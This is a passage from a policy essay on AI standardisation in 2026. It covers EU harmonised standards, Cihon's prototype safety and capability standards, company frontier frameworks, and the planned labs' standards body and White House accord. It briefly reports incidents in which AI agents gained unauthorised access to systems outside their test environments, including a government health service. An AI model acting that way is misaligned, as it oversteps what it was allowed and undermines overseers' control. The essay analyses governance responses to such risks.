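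The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, was the first to be cited in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. This was more than five years after JTC 21 began. The standard covers how a provider manages quality, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or secure.

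By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the date for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI wasn't postponed and took effect in August 2026.

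Cihon describes governments giving legal force to standards that already exist. The EU instead passed a law that relied on standards nobody had written yet, and their absence was a main reason it had to postpone part of the law. Relying on unwritten standards gives companies that dislike a duty some reason to let the drafting drag on, whether or not any of them did so.

The standards may also be partly out of date by the time they are published. Nannini and colleagues studied AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software with little supervision. They note that the drafters recognised agents as a special problem, but important surveys of attacks on agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. A risk management standard doesn't provide a method for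 tracing such drift if researchers haven't found one.

### The proposal to speed things up

In October 2026, the Commission proposed rules to cut the average time it takes to develop a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready. It would also make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to consider the proposal.

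Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, explains that the new regulation would replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law Cihon cites for the use of standards in European procurement. Adach wrote for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing and welcomed the proposal.

Four years is still a long time in AI. At that pace, a standard requested in 2023 would arrive in 2027. The fallback could be faster, but it would give the Commission more control over the text and weaken the expert committees, which Cihon valued for their ability to reach consensus. Using outside specifications fits his ideas better because it resembles the PAS route into JTC 1.

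### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Who writes a standard matters more as the standard gains legal force. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the interests of any consultants among them, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It had already asked the Commission for affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly.

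In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission defended its supervision. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, including on how they involve small firms and civil society. But the Commission maintained that standard-setting is a private activity. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements, but it has no other power over the technical content.

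The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court didn't decide whether this extends to the drafting.

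Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman published the suggestions two days later as a request to the Commission, which isn't legally obliged to follow them.

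The complaint exposes a tension in Cihon's case for standards bodies, where a company's employee can have the same influence as an independent researcher and the public may never learn who employs the participants. This is tolerable for a Wi-Fi protocol, but much harder to defend when the standard helps decide whether a hiring system is lawful.

### International standards or European ones?

So far, Europe is mostly writing its own AI standards. All seven main drafts have European reference numbers, while three of the four supporting documents come from ISO/IEC. The reference numbers may exaggerate the difference, since European drafters can borrow concepts and methods from SC 42. But the documents closest to the Act's legal requirements are European, and the EU produced a new quality management standard almost three years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

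The EU has a reasonable case for using EN 18286 instead of ISO/IEC 42001, because a standard that lets firms choose their own objectives can't ensure that they meet objectives set by law. The TBT Agreement allows a government to depart from international standards that are ineffective or inappropriate for its aims, so the EU would have a plausible defence if another country complained. However, a company selling worldwide may need to satisfy both standards.

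The European standards could still become international in practice. If large AI companies find it easier to follow them everywhere, they may ask suppliers and other governments to adopt them too, as one would expect from Cihon's account of multinationals. The October proposal also calls for stronger EU coordination in international standardisation, which could help Europe bring its texts to ISO and IEC. But companies have little reason to spread EN 18286 abroad before the duties it supports apply, which for most high-risk systems will be December 2027 at the earliest.

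## Standards for frontier AI research and development

Because basic research is far removed from market transactions, Cihon thought AI researchers would have to create safety standards for it deliberately. He sketched two prototype standards, one for how labs carry out risky research and one for measuring what AI systems can do.

### A safety standard for research

As a modest first step, Cihon proposes that researchers compile their best safety practices into a checklist to complete before starting a project. He accepts that these practices are tentative. But many labs with advanced ambitions paid no attention to safety, and he thinks an incomplete checklist is better than nothing, as long as nobody expects too much of it. Later versions would add risk categories, certification and monitoring.

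Suppose a lab wants to train a model to run companies' computer networks. (The steps are Cihon's, but the details are invented.) The checklist has three entries, which Cihon took from DeepMind's safety team. Under *specification*, the researchers write down exactly what the model should do. For example, it may install updates on a customer's servers but must not touch anyone else's or switch off the logs. Under *robustness*, they record how they will keep it working properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, such as when an attacker hides instructions in an email. Under *assurance*, they explain how they will monitor the model and stop it if something goes wrong.

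The lab then looks up the project's risk tier in a separate standard, much as engineers do in functional safety. Another standard lists the safeguards for that tier. If the tier is high because the training run is large and the model will control other machines, the lab might have to keep the model off the open internet during training, test its hacking skills at fixed intervals, and get a second team's approval to continue. An outside certifier checks the records and watches some of the tests.

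The final step is real-time monitoring of how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. Suppose a lab declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations on a cluster that performs 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. The run should take about 43 days. If the cluster is still training at full speed after 86 days, the lab has performed about twice as many calculations as it declared, and the certifier can ask why.

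This kind of monitoring is better at catching a hidden run than a careless one, because hardware data can't show whether anyone took the checklist seriously. A lab could also stay under a threshold by splitting up a project or finding methods that need less computing. Whoever owns the chips would also have to give the monitor access. Cihon grants that such a regime may be novel, but points to standards bodies' experience with safety in other new technologies.

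### A standard for measuring capabilities

The second prototype would let people assess AI systems in the same way everywhere. Labs could use the results to assign risk tiers, and governments could write them into agreements. Cihon compares this to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement. Countries can only hold each other to emissions targets if they count emissions in the same way. Similarly, if two governments agreed that labs must add extra safeguards before releasing a model above a certain level of hacking skill, they would need to use the same test of that skill.

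Capabilities are harder to measure than emissions because the score depends so much on the test procedure. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20% of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A limit of 50% would permit the model if testers allowed one attempt but forbid it if they allowed ten. A standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the time and the budget.

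Standards committees are good at settling details like these, but they can do less about developers who train their models on a published test, or about new skills that an old test doesn't cover. Cihon concedes that a measurement standard can't come before the fundamental research it depends on. In 2019 he had in mind benchmarks such as GLUE, which combined nine language tasks, and he expected researchers to build broader ones. Researchers adopt benchmarks they find useful on their own, so an international standard would matter mainly when everyone has to use the same benchmark.

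Demand for common standards has grown since then. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, and called for national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. However, someone still has to design the tests, which is harder than agreeing that standards are needed.

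### Partial openness and research culture

Cihon also hoped standards would help labs balance secrecy and openness. Labs can't reassure one another if they share nothing, but a lab that publishes everything may give a dangerous system to people who will misuse it. A public commitment to a standard falls in between. If a lab has a certificate for high-risk research, its rivals learn that it isolates and tests its models, but not how it trains them. Cihon calls this kind of partial openness "unambiguously good", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He suggests that later standards could define how open a lab should be.

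That is too strong, since rivals can infer from even a certificate that the lab is working on something risky. There is also a tension with the capability standard. Cihon warns that openly reporting capabilities could itself become dangerous, and a common test would produce scores that might alarm a competitor into hurrying. A trusted tester could reduce this problem by disclosing only whether a model exceeds an agreed threshold.

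Cihon gives four ways standards could change a lab's culture. Standards set expectations, so a lab that adopts a transparency standard commits itself to treating transparency as important. A lab that adopts an international standard also acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in its internal procedures. Researchers who repeatedly follow a standard's procedures come to treat them as routine. Finally, developers can build a standard into their tools, so that researchers must answer questions about risks and safeguards in the training software before they can start a run.

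Safety features built into tools can reach people who have never read the standard. But people click through prompts, and there may be no one at the keyboard. AI agents can now write and debug code for hours on their own, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Software that blocked a run until a named person had approved it would be safer.

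Cihon adds that advocates could reward responsible labs with good publicity and better recruits. Some researchers clearly care whether a lab is responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". But Anthropic had published a safety framework years earlier, so having one is evidently not enough to keep worried staff.

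### Company frameworks and the laws that use them

Frontier safety frameworks are the closest thing to Cihon's process standard. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets thresholds for them, and lists the safeguards it will need at each threshold. This resembles Cihon's risk tiers and required mitigations, except that each company chooses its own tiers, judges its own models and can rewrite the document. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is another case of the two-lab problem, in which one lab's precautions depend on the other's.

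The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, makes the frameworks more uniform. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess severe risks, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. Companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

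California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The California law doesn't name a standard or require an outside audit, so a developer could presumably cite ISO/IEC 42001, which has little to do with frontier risks.

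Laws like this make a company's promises legally binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A shared standard would reduce that incentive because no lab could weaken the requirements on its own.

Australia may go further. Its government plans to make frontier developers assess risks, report incidents and submit to third-party evaluation under a new regulator, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The plan is a response to a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service.

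### CAISI and early access to models

CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and research agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the intended output as voluntary guidelines that industry can use when writing standards.

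Most of the NIST initiative concerns what Cihon calls network standards. Companies already want their agents to connect to other firms' software, so they would probably develop protocols without much help. The work on security evaluations is closer to his capability standard, and companies have less reason to do it themselves. NIST describes the initiative as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which seems unlikely to build trust with China.

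Government testers are also short of time. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. A month may be enough to run an existing test but is hardly enough to develop a new one, so an agreed set of tests would be especially useful.

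### The labs' own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokers. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three had been talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

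The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan cites reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. No launch had been reported by early December.

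The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. An expelled broker loses much of its business. The labs haven't set out any enforcement powers for their own body, and without a law requiring membership, a lab that disliked a rule could leave. As in the two-lab example, membership has to bring a benefit that careless labs can't get. Cloud customers or insurers might provide one by insisting on membership, but there is no sign yet that they will.

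Outsiders also object to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. His worry is fair, since an expensive test is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google.

### The White House accord

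On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, but it is unclear how these meetings relate to the body that three of them are planning.

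The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies before a model has any customers, which is when Cihon expected market incentives to fail. It came about partly because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models accessed systems outside their test environments.

At a meeting in December, the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold the board committee's review, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The January deadline is 59 days after the meeting, less time than ISO and IEC allow for a single vote on a draft.

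This speed has drawbacks. Each company apparently sets its own minimum standards as internal rules, so two companies could meet the deadline with very different standards. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so it is unclear what they will audit against at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding but said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms similarly.

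### Who checks and what happens after a breach

None of these arrangements is a formal standard, and they differ mostly in enforcement.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | After a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company frameworks | Company policy | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The company decides, unless a law applies |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act |
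| California's SB 53 | Law | The developer and the state | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Australia's plan | Proposal | A new regulator and outside evaluators | Action by the regulator |
| CAISI's agent initiative | Source of voluntary guidelines | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
| Labs' standards body | Planned | Probably auditors it certifies | Undecided |

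A million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on computing, so the publicity from a Californian case would probably matter more than the penalty. The EU's percentage fines are a more serious threat.

### Which venue suits frontier standards

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, is slow and has few frontier researchers, but American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together there. Governments are also used to putting ISO and IEC standards into law. Cihon thought standards bodies would have more reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulation, and the reaction to the labs' plan suggests he was right about legitimacy.

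Government institutes can act faster and can test models before release. Their staff answer to elected governments and don't depend on selling the models. But an institute has authority only in its own country, and a new administration can change its priorities.

An industry body would probably have the most expertise, computing power and money, and could revise a test within weeks, so it would be well suited to developing tests. But it would also have the clearest conflict of interest, so it would be a poor choice for deciding which results are acceptable.

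A treaty would take the longest, and governments would have to want it, but it could set up inspections and, unlike the other venues, bind states. Cihon notes that the international treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards, so work in the other venues wouldn't be wasted if a treaty came later.

### Testing standards elsewhere before ISO

Cihon advised researchers to test safety procedures elsewhere before taking them to SC 42. He suggested that work at organisations such as OpenAI and university research centres could help. He also wanted each standard to have a plan identifying who might adopt it first and which policies could spread it.

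Events so far support this advice. Companies wrote the first frontier frameworks, and the EU and California then built rules around the same kind of document. This took about three years, roughly as long as SC 42 needed for ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Frameworks are also much easier to revise than international standards, which matters while nobody is sure where the thresholds should be.

But the frameworks have mainly shown that companies will adopt them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had one when their models got into outside systems. A proof of concept should include some evidence that the procedure works, and there is no good way to tell whether the incidents would have been worse without the frameworks.

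No one has shown that the move to ISO will succeed, either. The labs could submit a specification through the PAS route. Definitions, incident report formats and rules for auditors seem stable enough to try, but capability thresholds probably aren't. National bodies, including China's, would still have to vote on the text. All the companies behind the accord and the planned standards body are American, and Chinese labs have little reason to adopt rules that their American competitors wrote among themselves. China's experts may therefore need to help draft the text well before the vote.
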